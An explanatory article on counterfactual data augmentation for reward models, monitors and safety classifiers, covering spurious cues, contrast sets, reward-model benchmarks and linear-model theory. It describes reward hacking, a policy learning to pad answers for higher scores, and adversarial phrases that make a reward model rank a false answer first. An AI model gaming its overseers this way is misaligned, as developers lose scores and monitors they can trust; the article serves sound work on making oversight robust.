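# Counterfactual data augmentation for reward models, monitors and safety classifiers

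## What is counterfactual data augmentation, and what is an overseer model?

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) is a way of preparing training data for machine-learning models. A developer copies a training example so that the copy differs in one intended respect, decides the copy's correct label, and adds the labeled copy to the training set. This is meant to teach the model which differences between two texts should change its output and which should not.

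The method comes from research on text classifiers, programs that sort documents into classes. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones and positive reviews as negative ones. Each revised review had to fit its new label and stay coherent, and the workers were to make only necessary changes. The researchers then trained classifiers on the original and revised reviews together. *iFlip* (2026), a paper on generating such edits automatically, defines the method formally. An ordinary training set holds N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), each a text and its label. The augmented set adds an edited copy of each example with its own label, (x̃ᵢ, ŷᵢ), so one edit per example doubles the data.

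Developers now apply the same method to overseers, which are models that judge another model's outputs or actions. Overseers take four common forms. A reward model scores responses, and developers then train another model to get higher scores. A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model that receives written instructions, a question and one or more answers, and returns a verdict. A safety classifier labels requests or responses as permitted or forbidden. A monitor reads a record of an AI agent's actions, such as the commands it runs, and sometimes its written reasoning, and flags steps that look harmful or unauthorised. These categories overlap, since a developer can prompt a judge to act as a monitor.

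### From preferences to a score

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the faults of reward models with the prompt "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" One of its plain answers is "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." Suppose a second answer makes the same three claims in three times as many words, and a human annotator reads both and picks the better one. A preference dataset consists of many such choices, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

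The usual reward model, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, is a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal representation of prompt and answer into a single number. To connect these numbers with the annotators' choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred over B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

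The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores the wordy answer at 2.0 and the plain one at 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that an annotator would pick the wordy answer about 82 times in 100. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same result.

Training tries to minimize a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. The loss would be about 0.20 if the annotator chose the wordy answer and about 1.70 if they chose the plain one. In the second case, the next update would raise the plain answer's score and lower the wordy answer's.

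### How a spurious cue gets in

This procedure does not give the reward model the annotator's reasons for choosing an answer. Annotators may prefer longer answers because these tend to contain more information, and a model that has learned only that longer is better will then predict many of their choices correctly. Length here is a spurious cue, which is a feature that correlates with the right label in the training data but does not make it right.

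*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives two conditions for such a cue to arise. Some factor must be informative about both the text and the label in the training data, and its relationship with the label must be able to change in other data. In the paper's example, a program predicts a diagnosis from patient records collected at several hospitals, which differ in how common the condition is and in how staff write. A hospital's writing style therefore predicts the diagnosis across the whole training set, but it is useless within any single hospital and fails at a new one. Similarly, if most of the harmful transcripts in a monitor's training data come from one software tool, the monitor can learn to treat the tool's name as a sign of harm.

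Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) apply the distinction to reward models in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They divide the attributes of an answer into causal ones, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting, and assume that an answer's true quality depends only on the question and the causal attributes. Collecting the data again with other annotators would not change the link between accuracy and quality, but it might weaken or reverse the link between length and quality. They also assume that there are many spurious attributes and that nobody has a full list of them.

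The division is a judgement about the task, so the same feature can fall on either side. Length, for example, is part of what makes an answer right when the user asks for one sentence. Counting annotators' choices can't settle which side a feature belongs on. Bharadwaj and colleagues look at pairs in which only one of the two answers has a given feature, such as a numbered list, and count how often the annotators chose that answer. A share well above half shows that a reward model could use the list as a shortcut, but not whether the annotators liked the list itself or something that tends to come with lists. Finding that out requires a comparison in which only the list changes.

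### What a policy does with the score

A small error in a reward model matters because another model trains on its scores. That other model is the policy. In each round the policy receives prompts and writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Lambert writes the aim as

maximise: average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

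The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model that training began with. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The developer sets β. A larger value keeps the policy closer to its starting point, where it still writes ordinary text, but leaves it less free to increase the score.

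Lambert also derives the policy that best balances the two terms. This policy multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The wordy exercise answer scores 1.5 points more than the plain one, so full training multiplies the odds of wordy against plain by e^(1.5/β), which is about 4.5 when β is 1 and about 20 when β is 0.5. The penalty limits this shift but doesn't reverse it, so if the extra 1.5 points are a reward for empty words, the policy learns to write them, which is a simple case of reward hacking.

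A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, classes this as using more computation at answering time, since the policy's weights don't change. The reward model's errors still affect what the user receives. If the policy pads one answer in ten and the reward model always scores padded answers above plain ones, then with N = 16 the user receives a padded answer 81% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the sixteen is padded.

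### Two kinds of edit

CDA tries to correct the reward model before any of this starts. An edited pair is an example and a copy changed in one intended respect. A label-changing edit changes the correct verdict, while a label-preserving edit leaves it the same. The table shows one edit of each kind applied to the plain exercise answer. It also gives the labels for a simpler overseer that answers yes or no to "Is every claim in this answer accurate?"

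| Edit | Edited answer | Label for a reward model comparing it with the original | Label for the yes-or-no overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-changing: insert a factual error | Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, weakens muscles, and reduces stress. | The original wins (target probability 1) | Changes from yes to no |
| Label-preserving: pad with empty words | It is worth pointing out that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, also strengthens muscles, and, in addition to all of this, reduces stress. | Tie (target probability 0.5) | Stays yes |

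The error changes a single word and keeps the length the same, so length cannot explain the label. The padding more than doubles the word count but adds no claim, and this edit is labeled as making no difference in quality.

Srivastava and colleagues use these targets for the two kinds of pair. They train on label-changing pairs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. For ties, they average the losses for the two possible winners: −½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], where d is the difference between the scores. This average is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 0.95 when either answer leads by 1.5, so training pulls the scores together.

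A tie is one defensible label for padding, but many readers would call the padded answer worse, and a developer who agrees with them should label the plain answer as the winner. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoid this direct comparison. They start from a chosen and a rejected answer that both lack the cue, rewrite the rejected one to add the cue, and keep the original label. Such pairs teach the reward model to penalize padding, whereas ties teach it to give padding no weight.

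When an overseer judges one answer at a time, each answer has its own label. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a procedure for judges that decide whether an answer meets a stated criterion. One language model rewrites the answer so that it should receive the opposite label. Another compares the original with the rewrite twice, reversing their order the second time. The procedure adds the pair to the training data only if both comparisons agree with the original label, and it stops trying on that item after a fixed number of failed attempts. This check helps keep wrong labels out of the training set, since a language model asked to make an answer fail may produce one that still passes.

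Feder and colleagues list three general ways to make edits. People write fluent, accurate edits but are expensive. Programs that swap words from a list are cheap, and work when the attribute is expressed in a few words, such as pronouns. Language models could write edits as fluently as people do for about the cost of word-swapping programs, and recent work on overseers relies on them heavily.

### Contrast sets and adversarial examples

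Edited examples are also used for testing. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) defines a contrast set as a test example together with small edits of it, most of which change the correct label. One set starts with a pair of photographs and a true sentence about two chow dogs standing face to face. Changing the dogs to cats, or two dogs to three, makes the sentence false but keeps most of its words. Under the strictest score, contrast consistency, a model passes a set only if it gets every example in it right.

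The sentence about exercise weakening muscles could appear in a training set or a contrast set, since the two differ in how they are used. Gardner and colleagues keep their contrast sets out of training because a model trained on similar edits might pass by picking up regularities in the edits themselves. They also want experts on the task to write the edits without consulting any model's answers, so that the test isn't biased towards one system's quirks.

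To make an adversarial example, someone picks a particular model and looks for a change to the input that alters the model's decision but not the correct label. For the exercise prompt, an attacker might try hundreds of opening phrases until one makes the reward model score the "weakens muscles" answer above the accurate one. The phrase doesn't make the answer any truer, and it may not affect a different reward model, but the attacker keeps it because this model fails on it. A developer chooses an ordinary CDA edit for its effect on the correct label, whether or not a model fails on it.

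### What "counterfactual" means for a text

The term "counterfactual" comes from the study of causes, where it means what would have happened had one thing been different. In the hospital example of Feder and colleagues, the counterfactual is the record that staff would have written about a patient with the same diagnosis at a different hospital, which nobody ever sees. The counterfactual of the exercise answer is the text the writer would have produced if they had been wrong about muscles and everything else had been the same.

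Papers differ on how much else may change along with the attribute. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) requires the two texts to be identical in everything but the attribute. Srivastava and colleagues hold fixed the circumstances that produced the answer but let the change affect other features. For example, a writer who believed that exercise weakens muscles might also have warned the reader against lifting weights. The counterfactual would include that warning under the second definition but not under the first. Feder and colleagues raise the same difficulty with a text that an editor changes from American to British English. The editor must change "colors" to "colours", but whether to change "congress" to "parliament" depends on what else the change of country is taken to affect.

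In practice, a developer asks for a rewrite, which only approximates either ideal. Reber and colleagues observe that GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, nearly always corrects typing errors when asked to change something else, such as the sentiment of a review. If the original had errors and the copy has none, the pair differs in two respects, and an overseer trained on it can learn to associate the label with the wrong one. To measure how a reward model responds to an attribute, they propose rewriting twice. For length, a developer would lengthen the answer, shorten the result, and compare these two rewrites, leaving out the original. Both have been through the rewriter, so the corrections cancel out. This relies on the assumption that the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the attribute.

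The first assumption is hard to meet for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate verbosity with a longer version of an answer about exercise. The longer version recommends jogging or cycling, specifies thirty minutes a day, mentions cortisol, and weakens "improves" to "may experience". A reward model that prefers it might be responding to the extra words, the technical vocabulary or the additional advice. If a developer labelled the pair a tie, the reward model would learn to ignore the padding, but also to give no credit for specifying thirty minutes a day.

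## How do contrast sets reveal reliance on the wrong cue?

An overseer that relies on a spurious cue can still do well on an ordinary test. Developers usually split one body of examples at random into a training set and a test set, so a cue that predicts the label in one also predicts it in the other. Gardner and colleagues give the example of a dataset of sentence pairs, where a classifier must decide, among other things, whether the second sentence follows from the first or contradicts it. In both the training set and the test set, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" often appear in second sentences that contradict the first but almost never in ones that follow from it. A classifier can therefore gain accuracy by answering "contradiction" whenever it finds the word "cat", without comparing the sentences.

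Gardner and colleagues call the missing cases, such as sentences that mention cats and do follow, systematic gaps. Collecting more data the same way would leave similar gaps, because the annotators would have the same habits, and nobody can fill every gap by hand. Gardner and colleagues instead propose filling in a small area around each of many test examples.

The formal definition of a contrast set uses a test example x, a measure d of the distance between two inputs, and a small number ε. The local decision boundary around x is the set {(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}, which contains every input close to x together with its correct label y′. A contrast set C(x) is any sample from this set, usually chosen so that y′ differs from the label of x. A model has contrast consistency on C(x) if it labels every member correctly. There is no good formula for the distance between two sentences, so instead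 of computing d, experts judge which edits are small but change the meaning.

### High accuracy with no consistency

Suppose an overseer judges whether each of 100 answers is accurate by returning "yes" for every answer longer than fifty words. The accurate answers in this test set tend to be longer, so the rule gets 90 of the 100 right. A developer then changes one word in a copy of each answer, which reverses the correct label but keeps the length the same. The overseer returns the same verdict on each copy as on its original, so it gets exactly one member of every pair right. Its accuracy is 90% on the originals and 10% on the copies, and its consistency, the share of pairs in which it gets both members right, is zero.

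Real models fall between this extreme and perfect consistency. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, work out the range of consistency possible at a given accuracy. If a test has n pairs and a model gets a of the 2n items right, it gets both items right in at least a − n pairs (or zero, if that is negative) and at most a/2. With 100 pairs and 150 correct items, accuracy is 75% and consistency can be anything from 50% to 75%.

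They also propose a measure called relative consistency, the probability that a model with the same number of correct answers, spread at random over the pairs, would be no more consistent than the model being tested. A value near zero means the model gets one member of a pair right and the other wrong more often than chance would explain, as the length rule does. The calculation assumes that all items are equally difficult, which is not true of real test items.

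### Ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten existing datasets. Researchers who knew each dataset well, usually its original authors, wrote the edits. An edit typically took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples took 17 to 50 hours. Edits for grammatical parsing took 10 to 15 minutes each, because few sentences allowed the required change and the annotators had to redo part of the grammatical analysis each time.

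The model tested on each dataset was at or near the best available in 2020 and had been trained only on the original training data. The contrast column below covers only the edited examples, while consistency also requires the model to get the original right. Scores are percentages correct, except in the first two columns for DROP and Quoref, which give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

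| Dataset | Task | Original test | Contrast set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
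| DROP | Questions about numbers and order in a paragraph | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Questions that depend on what a pronoun refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a stated cause and effect to a new case | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | How long or how often do everyday events happen? | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

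The drops range from 4.6 percentage points on PERSPECTRUM to 25.7 on DROP. The consistency scores are harder to compare across datasets because a larger contrast set gives a model more chances to fail. BoolQ has almost five edits per set and PERSPECTRUM has one.

Models might have scored lower on the edited examples because those examples were harder. To check this, members of the team answered at least 100 original questions and their edited versions from each of four datasets, and nobody answered items they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref, while the models' scores fell by 9.6, 4.6, 15.2 and 15.1 points respectively. Difficulty could account for nearly half of the models' drop on Quoref, but for much less of it on IMDb and ROPES.

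Labeling each edit by type can help locate the cue. In the original DROP data, questions about which event came first usually follow the order of the paragraph. The DROP model scored 47.3 when annotators rearranged the events or changed their dates, compared with 67.5 when they added a step of reasoning to the question. The lower score is consistent with the model having learned to rely on the order of the text.

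The parsing result is the clearest case of a wrong cue. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase modifies "talks". If the ending becomes "with great urgency", it modifies "demanded". The parser was right about both versions in only 17.3% of pairs, although the same type of parser scores 95.7% on a standard parsing benchmark. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser had a fixed preference for attaching "with" to one word or the other and almost never changed its choice based on the rest of the phrase.

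Johnson and Marasović's calculations support this reading. The parser's accuracy averaged over originals and edits was about 55%, so if its errors were independent, it would have gotten both members right in about 31% of pairs. Its relative consistency is close to zero. The ROPES model had almost the same consistency, 17.6%, but its average accuracy was only 40%, and its relative consistency is 97.8%. That model got many questions wrong, but it didn't show the parser's pattern, in which getting one half of a pair right made getting the other right less likely.

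Some much newer language models also combine high accuracy with low consistency. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tests models on 350 families of five logically related questions, written using changes such as double negation and contrapositives (turning "if A then B" into "if not B then not A"). OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but gave consistent answers in only 60.3% of the families. With more reasoning effort, its consistency rose to 85.4%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini reached 96.9%. Simple rewording caused few errors, so the failures seem to come more from difficulty with logic than from reliance on a superficial cue.

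### Why a pass proves little

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power". They can show that a model makes errors near a test example, but not that it makes none, because annotators label only a few of the many possible inputs nearby. For example, an overseer could correctly judge a pair of sentences saying that exercise strengthens or weakens muscles by treating the word "weakens" as a sign of error. It would then reject the true sentence "Prolonged bed rest weakens muscles", but the contrast set would miss this error if it didn't include that sentence.

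The choice of edits also affects what a failure means. If the annotators had kept only the sentences that fooled their parser, that selection would have guaranteed it a low score, and a different parser could have looked better merely because it made different mistakes. Gardner and colleagues therefore let annotators try a model on a handful of edits when deciding which phenomena to study, but not while writing the test. They also doubt that programs can write most label-changing edits, since a program that reliably changes an example's correct label would usually need to be able to do the task already.

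### Substance against style in reward models

Tests for reward models apply the same idea to scores, and language models write much of the text. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) begins with three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gives a score of 4.48 to a correct answer that mentions quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowers the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raises its score to 4.66.

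Their benchmark has roughly 1,300 prompts in four domains. For chat, GPT-4o wrote correct answers and then versions with factual errors, and people checked both. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several GPT-4o answers to each problem and used reference solutions or automatic tests to pick one right and one wrong. The safety prompts include harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and harmless ones that sound alarming, which it should answer. Many of these pairs differ by much more than a small edit, so they are looser than Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets.

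GPT-4o then wrote each answer in three styles: a short summary, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each style of the right answer with each style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Easy" accuracy covers the three in which the right answer has the richer style, meaning it is longer or more heavily formatted. "Normal" covers the three with matching styles, and "Hard" the three in which the wrong answer has the richer style. A reward model whose scores depended only on substance would have the same accuracy on all three measures. The table compares four of the published results with a hypothetical model that always scores the richer style higher and picks at random when the styles match.

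| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical model using style alone | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| BTRM (Qwen2, 7B) | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

Skywork's model had the best overall average of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested, but it scored below chance on Hard, as did 12 others in the top 20. SOLAR has the highest Hard score in the table, but its Easy score is even lower, which suggests that it favours plain answers. A high Hard score is therefore good evidence that a model responds to substance only if its Easy score is also high.

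Developers have since made large gains on this benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), trained on a much larger and more carefully selected set of preferences, scores 91.9% on Easy and 70.1% on Hard. But the bias is still easy to reproduce. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model in the usual way on a public preference dataset, and it scored 87.6% on Easy and 42.4% on Hard.

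The style comparisons vary content as well as length. In the chat domain, the short correct answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the detailed wrong ones average 406, so the short answers must leave out information. A reward model that scores the long answer higher may be responding to the extra content as well as the extra words. The higher score is still wrong, since the long answer contains a factual error, but it may result from giving the error too little weight relative to the detail.

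It is also uncertain how well the scores predict the quality of a policy. For four reward models, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between benchmark scores and the performance of the policies trained on them on mathematics, code and safety tasks (p = 0.07). The correlation for RewardBench, an older and widely used benchmark, was 0.21. Four reward models is a small sample, and *R-Align* (2026) describes two judges with similar scores on three other benchmarks, where the policy trained with one of the judges collapsed in quality during training.

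### Edits that should leave the ranking alone

In all of RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solution puts the final number in a box, using a typesetting command, and the incorrect one puts it under the heading "Answer", so a reward model can pick the right solution from the format alone. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, swapped the two formats and found that accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes the same flaw and describes RewardBench scores as nearly saturated, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model can check mathematics.

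The format swap is one of 28 transformations that Wu and colleagues apply to RewardBench. All are meant to preserve either the meaning or at least the correct ranking of the two answers, so they test for the opposite fault from a typical contrast set: a verdict that changes when it shouldn't. Wu and colleagues sort them into three groups:

- Controlled changes follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the answers.
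- Naturalistic changes imitate ordinary noise, including paraphrases, typing errors and mistakes in speech recognition.
- Domain-specific changes affect code, mathematics or safety prompts. One adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the incorrect one, which has no effect on what either program does.

Most transformations alter both answers in the same way, so they should leave the order unchanged. Quotation marks, for example, might justify a lower score for style, but they should lower both scores alike. Wu and colleagues therefore measure how often the reward model still ranks the better answer first. The order is less certain to hold under the naturalistic changes, because a paraphrase or a deleted word can alter the meaning, so part of the drop in accuracy may be legitimate.

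They tested ten of the leading models on RewardBench, seven that output a score and three that name the better answer in text. Accuracy fell substantially for both types and for both large and small models, often to below 50%. The scoring model that ranked first on the original data lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. A developer who chose it for its benchmark score might have chosen a different model if the benchmark had presented the same questions in another form.

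### Measuring the effect of a single attribute

A change in ranking shows that an edit mattered, but not how many points an attribute adds to the score. Reber and colleagues define the effect of an attribute as the average of R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0)), where R is the reward model's score and Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of one answer that differ only in having or lacking the attribute. Keeping the rest of the answer the same matters because the long answers in a sample, for example, may also be more accurate, in which case the difference between the average scores of long and short answers includes the reward for accuracy.

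RATE estimates how much an attribute affects a reward model's score. It rewrites each answer twice, so that one rewrite has the attribute and the other lacks it, and averages the difference between the two rewrites' scores. Producing both rewrites for 25,000 film reviews cost about $60.

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on an effect that should be zero, that of starting a review with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel. A review starting "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that the opening vowel lowers the score by two points. A second rewrite, which began with "It" again but kept the corrected spelling, also scored −5.6. RATE compares the two rewrites, so it gives an effect of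 zero. Across the dataset, the estimates from single rewrites and from plain averages became less accurate as the number of typing errors grew, while RATE's stayed near zero.

RATE estimated much smaller effects of length on leading reward models' scores than plain averages did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly a product of poor measurement. This is compatible with the low Hard scores on RM-Bench, because the longer answers there also contain more information and often more formatting. RATE's figures for length are uncertain too, because its assumption about side effects is hard to meet for length and no independent check shows whether a rewrite changed only what it should.

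RATE and RM-Bench have both been applied to OffsetBias, a reward model built to reduce several biases, including length bias, found in the earlier FsfairX. According to RATE, length bias fell less than plain averages implied, and OffsetBias may have started to penalize complexity. On RM-Bench, OffsetBias scored 50.2% on Hard, compared with 43.3% for FsfairX, and 84.6% on Easy, compared with 86.5%.

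## Why should edited pairs remove a spurious cue, and when do they fail to?

Contrast sets can reveal that an overseer relies on a spurious cue, but ending that reliance takes different training data. The argument for using edited pairs is causal. When two features nearly always occur together, a model can't learn from ordinary examples which one determines the label, but an edit can change one and keep the other. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) works through this argument in a small linear model. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) uses a similar model to examine when the argument fails.

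### Why a model uses the cue at all

In the first version of Kaushik and colleagues' model, a hidden factor influences both a real feature and a cue, but only the real feature influences the label. For a reward model, the hidden factor could be the writer's effort, which makes an answer more accurate and longer, while annotators care only about accuracy. The researchers predict the label by least squares, which minimizes the average squared error. If the model measures accuracy exactly, length gets a weight of zero, because it adds no information.

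Measurement error shifts weight from accuracy to length. Suppose every influence has strength 1 and every source of random variation has variance 1. Without measurement error, the weights are 1 on accuracy and 0 on length. If the model measures accuracy with an error of variance 1, they become 0.6 and 0.2, and as the error variance grows without limit, they approach 0 and 0.5. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a neural network's imperfect representation of a text acts like measurement error. If so, we should expect an overseer to rely on length most where it measures accuracy worst. More data of the same kind would not help, since these are the weights for an unlimited sample.

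In the second version, the label influences the text, as when a reviewer's opinion determines the words of a review. The cue then gets some weight even without measurement error, because each feature is an imperfect sign of the label and using both improves the prediction.

Editing breaks the link between the cue and the label, because the original and the copy have opposite labels but the same value of the cue. In the film reviews that crowd workers revised in 2019, "horror" had appeared mostly in negative reviews. The workers kept the word when they reversed a review's sentiment, so across the originals and copies together it was no longer associated with either label. Srivastava and colleagues start from a similar causal graph for reward models.

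### The condition for success

Joshi and He use the second version. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has real features, whose relationship with the label never changes, and cues, whose relationship with it may be different at test time:

real features = y × μᵣ + noise, cues = y × μₛ + noise

Here μᵣ and μₛ are the averages of the real features and the cues in the positive class. An edit reverses the label and shifts the features. Joshi and He show that the best edit moves the real features by −2yμᵣ, from the average of one class to the average of the other, and leaves the cues unchanged. When the training data includes the edited copies, least squares gives the cues zero weight and the real features the weights they would have had without any cues. The proof requires the edits to change every real feature, because the model cannot distinguish an unchanged one from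 a cue.

In a simple example, a model predicts the label from two real features, accuracy (r₁) and relevance (r₂), and one spurious cue, length (s). Each of the three equals the label plus noise with variance 1. In the original data, the average square of each feature is 2, the average product of any two features is 1, and the average product of each feature with the label is 1. The least-squares weights are equal and satisfy 2w + w + w = 1, so each feature gets a weight of 0.25.

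If we now add one copy of each example with only r₁ and the label switched, r₂ and s point to the wrong label in every copy. Their average product with the label is +1 in the originals and −1 in the copies, so it is 0 overall. Their average products with r₁ also cancel. The equation for r₁ becomes 2w = 1, which gives it a weight of 0.5, while r₂ and s get zero. The model therefore ignores relevance (r₂) as well as the cue (s). If the copies instead switch r₁, r₂ and the label, only s cancels out, and 2w + w = 1 gives each real feature a weight of one third.

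The model predicts the sign of the weighted sum. With the original weights and a reversed cue, the sum for a positive example averages 0.25 × (1 + 1 − 1) = 0.25 and has a standard deviation of 0.43, so it is positive about 72% of the time. The table gives the accuracy for each case, including one in which the cue becomes pure noise.

| Training data | Weights on r₁, r₂ and s | Cue holds | Cue is noise | Cue reverses |
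|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 96% | 88% | 72% |
| Plus copies with r₁ edited | 0.5, 0, 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Plus copies with r₁ and r₂ edited | 0.33, 0.33, 0 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Plus copies, half with r₁ edited and half with r₂ | 0.29, 0.29, −0.14 | 84% | 91% | 95% |

Whether incomplete edits help depends on what happens to the cue. Editing r₁ alone improves performance by 12 percentage points if the cue reverses, but reduces it by 12 if the cue holds and by about 4 if the cue turns into noise. Even complete edits reduce performance by 4 points when the cue holds, because the model stops using a feature that is still predictive. The corrected model will therefore look worse on an ordinary test set, where the cue still holds.

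Joshi and He give a more general result for the case where the cue becomes noise. They measure how far a model's predictions are from those of an ideal model that uses all the real features and no cues, and they assume that the real features together are as informative as the cues. Let m be the share of the real signal that the edits cover. According to their proposition, incomplete edits do worse than no edits whenever m is below about 0.767. But the proof leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited real features. With that term included, the error after incomplete edits is (1 − m) / (2(1 + m)), compared with 1/6 for no edits, so incomplete edits do worse only when they cover less than half of the real signal (m < 0.5).

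Joshi and He give the example of a sentence about two children eating, which an editor contradicts by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model trained only on such pairs could learn to compare verbs and ignore numbers, so it would miss the contradiction if the editor changed "two" to "three" instead. Their experiments on real text also showed that training on one type of edit could lower accuracy on others. Similarly, a developer who only inserts factual errors could end up with a reward model that neglects relevance.

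Using fewer copies doesn't solve the problem. If the developer edits r₁ in only one example out of four, the weights are 0.43, 0.11 and 0.11. Relevance and length play the same role in this data, so they always get equal weights, and lowering one lowers the other.

Editing one real feature in some copies and the other in the rest, as in the last row of the table, restores the weight on relevance but overcorrects for length. In each of these copies, r₁ and r₂ point to different labels and s points to the old, wrong one. A negative weight on s therefore helps the model predict the correct label, so it learns to penalize length. Varied edits don't guarantee a weight of zero on s, at least in a linear model.

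### Editing the cue

A developer can make label-preserving edits instead. In the three-feature example, adding one copy of each original with only s switched also gives weights of one third, one third and zero. The developer needs to know the cue to do this, but doesn't need a list of real features.

If the edits miss a spurious cue, the model can end up relying on it more than before. Suppose formatting is a second spurious cue, also equal to the label plus noise. Trained on the original data, the model gives each of the four features a weight of 0.2. If the developer switches only length in the copies, its weight falls to zero, but the weights on the other three features, including formatting, each rise to 0.25.

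Label-changing edits can therefore remove cues that nobody has identified, but they have to cover everything that makes an answer good. Label-preserving edits don't have that requirement, but they have to cover every cue.

### Edits that go only part of the way

So far the edits have been exact, but *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) studies inexact label-preserving edits. Its main example is again a program that predicts diagnoses from medical notes, but here the cue is the caregiver's writing style. Ideally, the training data would include each note as every caregiver would have written it, with the diagnosis unchanged. In practice, a program has to estimate the missing versions.

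Feder and colleagues derive an upper limit on the classifier's error when style and diagnosis are unrelated. It adds up four terms:

- the classifier's error on the augmented training data
- a sampling term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of original notes
- the average distance between the generated notes and the ones the caregivers would really have written
- a remainder that disappears as the generated notes become accurate

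Collecting more notes shrinks the sampling term but doesn't fix bad rewrites. The three-feature example has the same limitation. If the label-preserving copies move s only halfway to the other class, its weight falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and if they move it a fifth of the way, its weight falls only to 0.21. Label-changing edits fail in the same way when the cue moves along with the real features. For example, an editor who makes answers inaccurate might also shorten them halfway to the typical length of an inaccurate answer. Length would then keep a weight of 0.125 however many pairs the developer added.

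The main alternative Feder and colleagues consider is reweighting, which changes how much each text counts instead of editing it. Each example gets the weight P(label) × P(cue) / P(label and cue), which makes label and cue unrelated in the weighted data. Suppose half of 1,000 patients have a condition, and one of two caregivers writes 90% of the notes on patients who have it and 10% of the notes on those who don't. The 900 notes that follow the pattern each get a weight of 0.56, and the 100 exceptions each get a weight of 5. With unlimited data, reweighting gives the best classifier that doesn't use style. With limited data, the result depends heavily on a few exceptions, and without any exceptions the method cannot work.

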